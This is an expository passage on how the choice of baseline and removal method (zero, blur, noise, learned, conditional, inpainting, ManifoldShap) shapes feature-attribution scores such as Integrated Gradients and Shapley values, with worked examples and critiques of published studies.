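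Here α is the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, or gradient, is the rate at which the output changes as feature i alone changes. The integral averages this rate over the line, and the first factor multiplies the average by the change in feature i from the baseline to the actual input.

The average is needed because the gradient at x itself can be misleading. Sturmfels and colleagues plotted an image classifier's output along the line from the baseline to the image. The output for the correct class rose early and then flattened, so small changes to the pixels near the original image barely changed it, even though the prediction depended on those pixels. Averaging over the whole line includes the part where the output was rising.

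The scores add up to f(x) − f(b) for any baseline b. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, 500 in the work of Sturmfels and colleagues. A large gap between the scores' total and f(x) − f(b) is a sign that the sum needs more points. If we use only the gradient at x and set b to zero, the formula becomes xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, a popular method called Input×Gradient. Higgs and colleagues classify it as having an implicit baseline, because the user never chooses the zero.

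We can apply the formula to the unit max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) from the first section, again explaining its output of 1 at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), the gradient for each input is 0 on the first half of the line and 1 on the second. The average is 0.5, so each input scores 0.5, the same as its Shapley value. With a baseline of (0, 1), x2 already equals its baseline value, so its first factor is 0. It therefore scores 0, and x1 gets the full credit of 1. The unit is symmetric in its two inputs, so the difference between their scores comes entirely from the baseline.

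The same factor produces a blind spot in photographs. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero, even if black pixels make up the object. Sturmfels and colleagues show an image of a killer whale that the model classifies correctly, but the method does not highlight the whale's black parts. With a baseline of another colour, pixels of that colour score zero instead. In the medical example, if a patient's blood sugar really were 0, a zero baseline would give that measurement a score of zero even though it made the model predict danger.

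Sundararajan and his co-workers knew about this and considered it part of what a baseline means, since a missing feature should get no credit. But nothing in an image distinguishes a pixel that is black because someone removed it from one that is black because it shows a whale. Leave-one-out and Shapley values also give no credit to an input that equals its baseline, as in the first section's example of a unit with a baseline of 1.

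### Distant, blurred, noisy and neutral baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues examined several ways to avoid the blind spot. The most direct is to move each pixel as far from its actual value as the permitted range allows. On a 0 to 255 scale, a pixel of 200 becomes 0 and a pixel of 50 becomes 255. No pixel can then equal its baseline. But the result is a two-tone negative of the photograph, in which a person could often still recognize the object, so it represents missing information poorly.

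Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. It looks like a loss of information to a person and avoids hard-edged patches, but it removes only fine detail. A pixel in the middle of a smooth area hardly changes when blurred, so it gets little credit, and scores relative to a blurred image favour edges and textures. A single-colour baseline has the same problem with pixels close to that colour.

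The two main noise baselines are uniform and Gaussian. Uniform noise draws each pixel at random from the permitted range and contains nothing of the original image. Some pixels land close to their actual values and get too little credit, but averaging the scores over many draws evens this out. Gaussian noise, as Sturmfels and colleagues used it, adds random amounts to the original pixels, so the image stays visible when the spread is small. In both versions neighbouring pixels vary independently, which they almost never do in photographs. Uniform noise is therefore one of the best baselines for erasing the original, but also one of the least similar to the training data.

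A *neutral* baseline is chosen by looking at the model's output instead of the input. Haug and colleagues describe a proposal by Izzo and co-workers to place the baseline on the decision boundary, where a classifier is undecided between two classes. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) extends the idea to many classes. It changes the image in small steps that push the prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes, and adds up the gradients along that path, so nobody has to decide what an empty image looks like. On six image classifiers, it did clearly better than the methods it was compared with on one numerical test of explanations and was competitive on others.

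A network can be undecided about an input that contains plenty of information, though. For example, a loan applicant with an excellent income and a terrible repayment record may sit exactly on the decision boundary. Equal probabilities also don't always express ignorance. If 1% of patients have a disease, someone who knows nothing about a particular patient should put the risk at 1%, not 50%. Martino and Tschiatschek allow other target predictions, so a user could aim for 1%, but the user would again be choosing a baseline.

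### Comparing baselines on images and tables

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. For 1,000 photographs that the network classified correctly, they used Integrated Gradients with each baseline to score the pixels. They then replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the mean or with blurred pixels, and measured how fast the output for the correct class fell. Uniform noise and baselines drawn from the training images outperformed most of the others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a baseline's result depends partly on how closely it matches the test's method of removing pixels.

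In another version of the test, Sturmfels and colleagues replaced a whole box around the centre of the high-scoring area. Every baseline then did about equally well, and only slightly better than random scores. They suggest this happened because objects usually lie near the middle of a photograph, which is also where the centre of random scores falls.

They declined to name a best baseline, partly because the altered images in these tests were out-of-distribution. Judging the explanations by eye is also unreliable. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits after adding a corner patch whose brightness indicated the correct answer. The output of a simple edge detector, which outlined the digits, looked like a sensible explanation. But the network made errors when they removed the patch, which showed that it had relied heavily on the patch.

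Haug and colleagues similarly compared baselines on five tabular datasets: motion-sensor readings, card payments, crime in US communities, spam e-mails and criminal defendants. They combined six kinds of baseline with four attribution methods, including Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They then replaced the highest-scoring features with random noise and recorded the drop in F1, a measure of accuracy that allows for unequal class sizes.

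No baseline was best in every case. Constant baselines, blurred baselines, baselines sampled from the training data, and Gaussian noise around the original values generally did well. Uniform noise and the most distant input often did little or no better than a random control, although uniform noise had done well on photographs. Haug and colleagues suggest that both produce values outside the distribution of the data. Columns in a table have very different distributions, and sampling uniformly over each column's range can make rare extremes as likely as typical values.

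Haug and colleagues standardized the continuous columns, so a constant of zero meant the mean of each of those columns. The constant baseline's good result is therefore only weak evidence about using zero in the original units. Blurring depends on the order of the columns, which is arbitrary in a table, so they averaged the blurred values over 1,000 random column orders. This averaging pulls every value towards a constant, and the blurred and constant baselines gave almost identical results. The researchers present the study as a starting point and deliberately kept the models simple, using a network with one hidden layer and, for Kernel SHAP, a support vector machine.

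### Learning the baseline from the network

All these baselines depend on someone's idea of what a missing input looks like. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, argue that a value's appearance is a poor guide, because a particular network may not respond to an odd-looking value but may respond strongly to a natural-looking one. They propose choosing the baseline by its effect on the network's *interactions*.

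An interaction is the part of the output that depends on a group of features being present together. For two features p and q, it is

U(p, q) = v(p, q) − v(p) − v(q) + v(∅)

where ∅ is the empty coalition. This is the amount left over after we account for what each feature adds on its own. For a coalition S of any size, the formula alternates in the same way over every smaller coalition L inside S:

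U(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) × v(L), summed over all L ⊆ S

Game theorists call U(S) the *Harsanyi dividend*. The dividends contain the same information as v, since adding up U(L) for every subset L of S gives v(S). If we divide each dividend U(S) equally among the features in S, the total that feature i receives is its Shapley value.

Ren and colleagues interpret a large interaction as a pattern the network has learned. For example, a bird classifier might respond to a forehead, eyes and a beak appearing together, and covering any one of them should remove that response. They report that usually fewer than 100 of the 2ⁿ possible interactions among n input variables are large enough to matter for a given input.

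On one account, a good baseline removes every interaction that involves the missing feature and creates no new ones. If a network responds to a bird's forehead, eyes and beak together, blurring the forehead may remove only part of that response. The interaction formula then assigns the rest to the eyes and beak, as if they formed a pattern of their own. Painting all three areas black may create a black line that the network responds to.

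The worked example is the function f = w(xp − 2)(xq − 3) at the input (3, 4), where both bracketed terms equal 1 and the output is w. The table gives v and the interaction for each coalition under two baselines.

| Features kept | v, baselines (2, 3) | U, baselines (2, 3) | v, baselines (1, 1) | U, baselines (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 2w | 2w |
| xp only | 0 | 0 | −2w | −4w |
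| xq only | 0 | 0 | −w | −3w |
| both | w | w | w | 6w |

With baselines of (2, 3), removing either feature makes its bracket, and so the product, zero. The only interaction is between the two features, and splitting it equally gives each a Shapley value of 0.5w. With baselines of (1, 1), removing a feature no longer makes its bracket zero, and the single interaction becomes four. The pair's interaction is now 6w, and half goes to each feature, so the Shapley values are −4w + 3w = −w for xp and −3w + 3w = 0 for xq. Ren and colleagues prove that in a product of this kind, m wrong baselines can turn one interaction into as many as 2^m.

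They conclude that the right baseline is the one that leaves the fewest large interactions over a set of inputs. Counting these directly is impractical when n is large. But the theorem also implies that wrong baselines break a large group's interaction into many interactions among smaller groups, so the method penalizes those instead. It measures how much v changes when one feature is added to a small set of present features, since that change contains only interactions among few features. Gradient descent then adjusts the baseline values to shrink these changes, while the network's weights stay fixed.

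To compare baselines, Ren and colleagues computed a ratio R on 20 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They divided each image into an 8 × 8 grid and masked cells at random. To calculate R, they took the total size of the interactions in the masked image, subtracted the total for pure noise, and divided the result by the total for the original image. Interactions that survive masking and new ones that the mask creates both raise R, so a lower R indicates a better baseline.

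| Dataset | Zero | Mean | Blur | Conditional removal | Learned baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.17 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

The learned values have the lowest R on both datasets, but R largely measures what the training procedure was designed to reduce. The result therefore shows that the procedure works, but doesn't show that its goal is the right one. The figures for the other rules are more informative, because nobody tuned those rules to lower R. On MNIST, masking with zeros left more total interaction than the original images contained, even after the subtraction for noise. Masking with the mean beat conditional removal on MNIST but came last on CIFAR-10, so even by this criterion no simple rule is reliably good. Computing interactions also requires masked runs, so R itself depends on a removal rule.

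### Is the simplest account the true one?

Ren and colleagues also tested their method on formulas with known answers. On 100 generated functions whose correct baselines were all 0 or 1, the learned baselines were on the correct side of 0.5 about 98% of the time. On functions from earlier work by Tsang and colleagues, the figure was between 87% and 92%. In another test on simple formulas, the learned baselines gave correct Shapley values for 100% of the inputs, compared with 83% for a zero baseline, 73% for a mean baseline and 34% for Kernel SHAP.

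The "correct" answers in these tests come from the same principle as the method, because Ren and colleagues derived them from the simplest set of interactions for each formula. In one case the answer also depends on how the formula is written. A test function contains the terms 1.15(x5 − 0.91) and −5x3, and the stated baselines are 0.91 for x5 and 0 for x3. But 1.15(x5 − 0.91) equals 1.15x5 − 1.0465, and in that form 0 looks like the natural baseline for x5 too. When x5 = 1, its score is 0.10 with a baseline of 0.91 and 1.15 with a baseline of 0. Eliminating the leftover constant doesn't require the 0.91 baseline, because shifting another feature's baseline would absorb the constant just as well.

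Ren and colleagues defend the principle with Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. But the competing accounts here explain different comparisons. In the worked example, the scores for baselines (1, 1) add up to −w because the output falls from 2w at (1, 1) to w at (3, 4). If (1, 1) is a typical customer and someone asks why this customer's output is lower, those scores are the relevant ones. The scores for (2, 3) are simpler, but they describe a comparison with a different customer from the one in the question.

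The principle can also lead to a baseline that defeats the purpose of the explanation. Suppose the unit min(1, x1 + x2) from the first section controls a fire alarm with two smoke detectors that report 0 or 1, so that either detector can set off the alarm. For these inputs the unit equals 1 − (x1 − 1)(x2 − 1). Apart from the constant, this is the same kind of product as before, so its correct baselines under Ren and colleagues' rule are (1, 1). An absent detector then counts as one that reports smoke.

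A baseline of 1 does give the simpler account. If we count the nonzero interactions across all four possible inputs, ignoring the empty coalition as the practical training procedure does, a baseline of 1 gives one and a baseline of 0 gives five. But when both detectors report smoke, the input equals the baseline of 1, so both detectors score zero and the alarm is left unexplained. A baseline of 0 gives each detector half the credit, which is a sensible answer for anyone who wants to know what set off the alarm.

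Two other results give learned baselines some support and depend less on the criterion. Ren and colleagues built a decision tree from AND and OR rules on MNIST, so that its structure determined the Shapley values. Learned baselines got 96.8% of the values right, a real but small advantage over zero, the mean and SHAP's usual baseline, which got about 93%. On census data, they also judged the learned explanations more reliable because these gave occupation more weight than marital status in predicting income, which fits everyday experience. The census result is weak evidence, since a network may well rely on marital status, just as the digit classifier relied on the patch in the corner.

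Learned baseline values can be far from the ordinary idea of absence. In a final experiment, Ren and colleagues used adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make a network fail, as the initial baselines. On MNIST, learning reduced the baseline's distance from the unaltered image from 2.33 to 0.43 for one network. They consider this a success because the method removed the harmful interactions, but the resulting "absent" input is close to an ordinary picture of the digit.

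### When zero is physically impossible

In physical problems, a baseline can violate the laws that the network has learned to approximate. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) computes Shapley values for *neural operators*, networks that take a whole field as input, such as the temperature at every point of a plate, and predict another field. For heat, a baseline of zero simply means that the masked region has no heat.

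The case is different for fluid seeping through porous ground, where the input is the permeability at each point, a measure of how easily fluid passes through. Setting a cell's permeability to zero turns it into a solid block that the fluid has to go around. The network was never trained on such a block, because its training data came from a distribution that produces only positive values. A similar problem arises for air or water moving past a wall, where setting the velocity to zero in the masked cells may contradict the boundary conditions that held in every training example.

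Stiller and colleagues compared the zero baseline with each sample's own mean on the porous-ground problem and on a second problem, in which a chemical spreads through a material that absorbs it. They used 30 test inputs per problem, with three output locations for each. To check the explanations, they added up the scores of random coalitions and measured how well these sums matched the network's outputs for the same masked inputs. On a grid of 1,024 cells, their method explained 95% of the variation with the zero baseline and 98.5% with the mean for porous ground. For the second problem, it explained 99% with the zero baseline and 91.5% with the mean.

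Both baselines gave good explanations by that test, but there was little agreement between the two sets of scores. Their median correlation was −0.24 for porous ground and −0.02 for the spreading chemical. Errors in estimating the Shapley values are unlikely to explain this, because Integrated Gradients scores computed with each baseline had a median correlation of at least 0.95 with the reference scores for the same baseline. In one porous-ground example, most of the credit went to the cells around the output location when the baseline was zero, since blocking those cells would cut off the flow, but it was spread over the whole field when the baseline was the mean.

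Replacing inputs with the mean of the same sample lets some information about the hidden cells reach the network, because the mean includes those cells. This breaks the second condition that Covert and colleagues set for removal rules. A mean over the training set avoids this problem and can preserve the usual boundary conditions. Stiller and colleagues used such means for airflow around a wing and flow past a cylinder. They recommend a mean baseline wherever zero is not a valid value, as with permeability or density, and near boundaries where zero would violate the physical conditions.

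### What to report with a baseline

Stiller and colleagues also recommend publishing the baseline with the scores, because the choice of baseline changes what the scores measure. Readers need the baseline value in the original units, or at least a label such as "zero" or "mean" with a statement of whether it applies before or after standardization. For a mean, they also need to know whether it was computed from one sample, from the whole training set or separately for each position.

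Attribution scores should be reported with f(b), the network's output on the baseline, because Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both divide f(x) − f(b) among the features. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 90% probability of showing a whale and gives a black image 40%. The scores account for only the 50-point difference, and the 40% suggests that black is not neutral for this network. The report should also mark features whose values equal or nearly equal their baselines, because their scores are close to zero by construction and don't show whether the network uses them.

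Higgs and colleagues note that choosing a baseline openly makes the question explicit. For a weather forecast, they suggest using the usual conditions for that day of the year, another forecast, or another member of an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts run from slightly different starting points. Each gives the reader a definite comparison, such as why this forecast is warmer than normal for the date. If there is no obvious comparison, researchers should compute the scores with at least two defensible baselines and report any feature whose rank or sign changes between them as depending on the choice.

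## Replacing missing inputs with values drawn from data

A fixed baseline compares the input with one chosen alternative. Researchers can instead take replacement values from real examples, run the network once for each, and average the outputs. They then don't have to choose a blank value, and every replacement value occurs in the data. Marginal removal draws these values without regard to the inputs that were kept, so it can produce impossible combinations. Conditional removal tries to avoid these by drawing values that fit the kept inputs, but this usually requires an extra model, which introduces its own errors.

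### The marginal procedure

Suppose we want to explain a network's output on one row of a table. Marginal removal needs a *background sample*, a set of K rows that usually come from the training data. The procedure has six steps:

1. Pick a coalition S of features to keep.
2. Take one row from the background sample.
3. Splice the two rows, with the kept features from the input and the absent features from the background row.
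4. Run the network on the spliced row.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for all K background rows and average the outputs. This average is the estimate of v(S).
6. Do the same for other coalitions, then compute the Shapley values or another attribution.

Each coalition therefore takes K runs of the network. Aas and colleagues used 1,000 draws per coalition in simulations with ten features. Ten features have 1,024 coalitions, so a single explanation takes about a million runs. Their example from a bank has 28 features, so covering every coalition would take about 268 billion runs.

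Kernel SHAP reduces the work by sampling coalitions. The Shapley values are the scores φ that minimize

Σ k(S) × [ v(S) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢ ]², where k(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

The outer sum runs over all coalitions, the inner sum runs over the features in S, and C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014. Most coalitions therefore hardly affect the answer, so a program can sample a limited number of coalitions at random, in proportion to their weights, and fit only their scores. The formula gives the empty and full coalitions infinite weight, so the program always includes both and makes the fit match their scores exactly.

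The random error of each average is inversely proportional to the square root of K, the number of background rows. If the outputs for a coalition have a standard deviation of 0.3, the error is about 0.03 with 100 background rows and 0.01 with 1,000. An error of 0.03 doesn't matter much for a feature that scores 0.4, but it can easily reverse the order of two features that score 0.02 and 0.04.

The scores add up to f(x) minus the network's average output on the background sample, so the sample determines what the explanation compares the input with. A larger sample doesn't help if its rows come from the wrong population. In Aas and colleagues' example of predicting a driver's risk of a crash, the scores account for the difference between that driver's predicted risk and the average risk of all licence holders.

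### An example with four rows

We can illustrate both kinds of removal with the unit max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), again at the input (1, 1). Suppose the data consist of four rows: (0, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0). Marginal removal replaces the removed features with their values from each of the four rows. Conditional removal uses only the rows that match the input on the kept features.

| Inputs kept | Unit receives (marginal) | v (marginal) | Unit receives (conditional) | v (conditional) |
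|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 0) | 0.25 | (0, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 0) | 0.25 |
| x1 only | (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 0) | 0.25 | (1, 1), (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| x2 only | (0, 1), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 1) | 0.5 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| both | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| **Shapley values of x1 and x2** | | (0.25, 0.5) | | (0.125, 0.625) |

Under marginal removal, x1 adds nothing if it enters first and 0.5 if it enters second, so it scores 0.25. For x2 the two changes are 0.25 and 0.75, so it scores 0.5. The unit is symmetric in its inputs, so the scores differ only because x1 equals 1 in half of the rows and x2 in a quarter. Conditional removal widens the gap because every row with x2 = 1 also has x1 = 1, so knowing that x2 = 1 is enough to know that the output is 1.

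Two of the four marginal draws for x2 use the input (0, 1), which never occurs in the data. A network that returned x2 would match the unit on all four rows and differ only at (0, 1), where it would return 1 instead of 0. Its marginal Shapley values would be (0, 0.75), but its conditional values would still be (0.125, 0.625).

The conditional value v for x2 alone depends on a single row, so adding one more row, (0, 1), would lower it from 1 to 0.5. The marginal values depend on the choice of background rows. If we drew replacements only from the last two rows, x1 would score 0 and x2 would score 0.5, because x1 already equals 1 in both.

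### Estimating conditional values in tables

Looking up matching rows works here because each column has only two values. Most tables have too few exact matches, so Aas and colleagues kept Kernel SHAP's way of sampling coalitions and changed only the source of the replacement values. They tried three estimators and a combination:

- *Gaussian.* This method assumes that the features jointly follow a normal distribution, with means and correlations estimated from the training data. A standard formula then gives the distribution of the absent features. For two features with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, keeping the first at 2 means drawing the second from around 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Marginal removal would draw it from around 0.
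- *Gaussian copula.* This method first converts each column to a normal shape according to the ranks of its values, applies the same formula, and converts the draws back. A skewed column such as income keeps its shape.
- *Nearest rows.* This method gives each training row a weight that falls with its distance D from the input, measured on the kept features only. The weight is exp(−D²/2σ²), and v(S) is the weighted average of the outputs on the spliced rows. A small σ relies on a few close rows and gives noisy estimates. A very large σ weights all rows equally, which is marginal removal again.
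- *Combined.* Nearest rows did well with up to about three kept features but worse with more, because few rows are close to the input on many features at once. The combined method uses nearest rows for the small coalitions and one of the other two methods for the rest.

Aas and colleagues simulated features from known distributions, so they could calculate accurate conditional Shapley values for comparison. With three normally distributed features and a linear model, ordinary Kernel SHAP had larger errors than all of the new estimators once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. The Gaussian method was best on Gaussian data, but the nearest-rows method did better when the data formed two clusters. The hardest test used ten skewed features and a boosted decision tree model.

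| Estimator | Mean absolute error of the Shapley values |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, marginal draws | 1.182 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Nearest rows | 0.307 |
| Nearest rows combined with copula | 0.236 |
| Nearest rows combined with Gaussian | 0.199 |

The new estimators also differ widely from each other. The copula's error on this data is more than twice that of the best combination. With real data, the correct values would be unknown, so a user could not measure these errors.

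Aas and colleagues also explained a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 summaries of customers' bank transactions. For one customer, a group of related features raised the predicted risk more than any other group according to the combined method, but lowered it the most according to marginal removal. They trust the combined result more because of the simulations.

### Training a model to fill the gaps

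These estimators become impractical for data with hundreds of features, such as images. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* proposes two methods that learn from the data instead.

The first is a generative model, a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses each example to a few numbers and a decoder network reconstructs the example from them. Frye and colleagues added a second encoder that receives only the kept features and is trained to predict the compressed numbers. They mark absent features with −1, a value that never occurs in their data. To estimate v(S), they pass the kept features through this second encoder, draw compressed numbers, decode them into complete examples, run the original network on those examples and average the outputs.

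The second method trains a *surrogate*, a network g that receives an example with some features masked and predicts the original network's output on the complete example. Training minimizes the squared error [ f(x) − g(x_S) ]² over random examples and coalitions. Many complete examples share the same kept features, and the prediction that minimizes squared error across them is the average of f's outputs on them. That average is the conditional v(S), so a well-trained surrogate gives it in one run without generating replacement values. Researchers also use surrogates to score explanations.

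The same squared error measures how good any estimate of v(S) is. The conditional average minimizes this error, but can't bring it to zero because the kept features don't fully determine the output. Frye and colleagues measured it on four datasets: drug use, the age of abalone (a shellfish), census income and handwritten digits from MNIST. The ten drug-use features were all yes/no answers, so the researchers could also compute the conditional average from matching rows.

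| Dataset | Marginal draws | Generative model | Surrogate | Matching rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | – |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | – |
| MNIST | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | – |

An entry's excess over the minimum is the average squared error in v(S). Taking the matching-row figure for drug use as the minimum, the typical error in a probability is about 0.02 for the surrogate, 0.10 for the generative model and 0.14 for marginal draws. The generative model therefore closed only part of the gap between marginal and conditional values. The minimum is unknown for the other three datasets, so the table shows which estimator is closest but not how close it is.

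The surrogate was also more consistent across training runs and needed about a tenth as many model evaluations for the same precision. But each network needs its own surrogate, while a single generative model can serve every network that uses the same data.

In one experiment, Frye and colleagues tested the explanations against a correct answer that doesn't depend on either definition of v(S). They simulated 10,000 examples with 20 features each. In 99% of the examples, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An outlier detector learned to find these examples perfectly, so a correct explanation should give the highest scores to the five features that disagree with the rest.

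Marginal explanations failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations failed far less often. When marginal removal combines part of a row of zeros with part of a row of ones, it creates a new outlier, which the detector responds to. This is good evidence against using marginal removal on models meant to detect unusual combinations, but weaker evidence against using it on models that mostly add up separate effects.

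In a second experiment, on hidden discrimination, Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned over $50,000. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when they switched the recorded sex. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. The marginal Shapley value for sex, averaged over the dataset, fell to zero, while conditional values were similar for both networks. The zero correctly describes how the retrained network uses the recorded sex, but it would mislead an auditor checking the predictions for discrimination.

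On MNIST, conditional explanations concentrated on the handwritten strokes, while marginal ones spread faintly across the digit. With marginal draws, almost all the credit came from coalitions that kept most of the pixels. The network couldn't make useful predictions once a larger share of the image came from other digits.

### Filling in photographs

For photographs, researchers can use an *inpainter*, a network trained to fill a hole in an image with content that fits the surroundings. A masked language model can do the same for text. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager et al., 2018) builds an inpainter into a method called FIDO, which searches for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the classifier's answer when the inpainter fills in the rest. Each pixel has a probability of being kept, which starts at 0.5. FIDO draws random masks from these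 probabilities, fills in the gaps, runs the classifier, and adjusts the probabilities to keep the class score high and the number of kept pixels low. It returns the final probabilities as the explanation.

Chang and colleagues compared six ways of filling the gaps on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. In one test, they drew a box around the highlighted pixels and counted an error if it overlapped too little with a box that people had drawn around the object. The strongest inpainter had the highest error rate of the six, at 57.0%. Three simple fills (the mean colour, blur and random noise) had error rates between 50.8% and 53.1%, and a box placed in the centre of every photograph had 46.9%. In the second test, they cropped each photograph to the highlighted box and gave lower, better scores to small crops in which the classifier still recognized the object. The strongest inpainter had the best score,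 −0.021, while the three simple fills scored between 0.728 and 0.836.

Chang and colleagues argue that the first test is unsuitable because a classifier may need only a small part of an object, while people draw boxes around the whole of it. That is reasonable, but the inpainter could also explain the small regions. If the method keeps a goose's head and the inpainter fills in a goose's body around it, the classifier again receives an image of a goose. The size of the region then depends on both what the classifier needs and how much the inpainter can reconstruct.

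In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) used an inpainter to fill in the background of photographs in which only a bird remained. The inpainter added feathers and beaks to the background because it had learned to fill holes from their surroundings, not to generate a scene around an object. Agarwal and Nguyen therefore reversed the task and searched for the smallest region that, once inpainted, reduced the probability of the correct class to chance.

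They also tested how well different fills remove an object. They cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in four ways, and measured how often a classifier still named the correct species.

| Fill | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blurred birds were three times more recognizable than inpainted ones, but the ratio for greyed-out birds was only 1.5, although Agarwal and Nguyen give three for both. Noise removed more than inpainting did. Realism is therefore a stronger argument for inpainting than thorough removal. A classifier gave one photograph a 0.832 probability of being a "freight car". Greying out random parts of the background, with the car still in view, reduced this to 0.003. A fall that large suggests that the grey areas themselves had disrupted the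 classification.

Agarwal and Nguyen used the inpainter in occlusion, LIME and a third method that learns which areas to blur. They report that the explanations were about as accurate as before, or more accurate, on three common tests. But when occlusion covered part of the freight car, the inpainter completed the car, so the probability fell less than with a grey patch.

A perfect inpainter would do this too. If we hide a dog's nose and the rest of its face is visible, the most likely content of the hole is a nose. The classifier's output then hardly changes, and the nose scores close to zero even if the classifier relies on it heavily. This correctly tells us what the classifier would output if we hadn't seen that part of the picture, but not what it would output for a dog without a nose. Chang and colleagues expect their method to improve as generative models improve. Better models should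 produce fewer stray feathers, but they will also be better at redrawing whatever we tried to remove.

These methods are also slow. FIDO takes about a minute per photograph on one GPU. The inpainter that Agarwal and Nguyen used takes about 0.2 seconds per image, and their version of occlusion covers 4,356 positions, so one explanation would take nearly 15 minutes.

### Discarding the implausible inputs

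Marginal removal needs no generative model and never deliberately redraws a missing part, but it produces inputs such as (0, 1) in the four-row example. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes keeping the marginal procedure but discarding those inputs. Blöbaum and Minorics had earlier argued for marginal removal on causal grounds in work with Janzing, so here they concede a point to critics of marginal removal.

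Their method, ManifoldShap, requires a set Z of plausible inputs and a classifier g that returns 1 for inputs in Z and 0 for all others. The value of a coalition is the marginal average over the plausible inputs only:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_A) × g(x_S, X_A) ] / E[ g(x_S, X_A) ]

For example, Z can be the region where the data density exceeds some threshold, or the smallest region that contains 99.9% of the data. If two networks differ by at most δ everywhere in Z, their values for any coalition also differ by at most δ, however much the networks differ outside Z.

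In the four-row example, suppose Z contains the three inputs that occur. Two of the four draws for x2 drop out, which raises its value from 0.5 to 1 and leaves the other values unchanged. The Shapley values become (0, 0.75). Although the unit adds its two inputs, x1 scores 0 because the output equals x2 on all three plausible inputs. The network that returns x2 now gets the same scores as the unit.

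ManifoldShap can still give a nonzero score to an input that the network doesn't use. If the network returns x1, marginal removal gives scores of (0.5, 0) on the same data, but ManifoldShap gives (0.25, 0.25), because fixing x2 at 1 makes every draw with x1 = 0 implausible. Taufiq and colleagues prove that an unused feature scores zero if the plausibility of an input doesn't depend on that feature, but this is seldom true of correlated data. When features determine each other completely, as in the two-network example with only (1, 1) and (−1, −1), ManifoldShap gives exactly the same scores as conditional removal.

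Taufiq and colleagues tested ManifoldShap on a function that returns x1 and ignores a second input, x2, whose correlation with x1 is 0.85. They counted how often x2 wrongly got the larger score across 500 examples. This happened for none of the examples with marginal removal, 4% with ManifoldShap and more than 30% with conditional removal. They then added 5·x2 to the function's output outside the region containing 99.9% of the data. After this change, x2 got the larger score for more than half of the examples with marginal removal and about 10% with ManifoldShap.

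They also repeated the attack by Slack and co-workers on records of 6,172 criminal defendants and on crime statistics for US communities. The classifier used only race on plausible inputs and only two irrelevant columns on all others. Marginal and conditional removal ranked an irrelevant column as the most important input more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most examples and never ranked an irrelevant column first.

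This test favoured the defence, because the same set Z defined where the attack began and which inputs the defence discarded. A real auditor doesn't know where an attacker's altered behaviour begins, and any such behaviour inside the auditor's own Z would still affect the scores. Taufiq and colleagues say that the choice of Z is critical and that accuracy suffers when plausible inputs are sparse. Almost every splice of two photographs is implausible, so the defence would keep few draws for image data.

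### Why plausibility makes exact explanations harder

Checking plausibility also has an inherent computational complexity, whatever the speed of a particular program. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studied this complexity for several kinds of explanation, including the *sufficient reason*, a set of features whose values guarantee the label however the other features change.

One example is a decision tree that classifies small images as the digit 0 or 1. For a tree, a computer can find a sufficient reason from which no pixel can be dropped, and it can do so in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But the pixels in a sufficient reason must guarantee the classification for every possible setting of the other pixels, including settings that produce images of cats or of nothing recognizable. A smaller set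 of pixels may fail only because of such images, so the explanation can be longer than it needs to be.

An obvious remedy is to count only the images that a detector accepts as in-distribution. Recognizing every plausible 0 and 1 is harder than telling them apart, so the detector may have to be a neural network. Amir and colleagues prove that finding the sufficient reason then becomes NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. To confirm a sufficient reason, a program must rule out any image that contains the fixed pixels, passes the detector and gets the other label. This is easy with the tree alone, but hard when the image must also pass the detector. Amir and colleagues also show that, in general, explaining a classifier together with a detector is at least as hard as explaining the detector.

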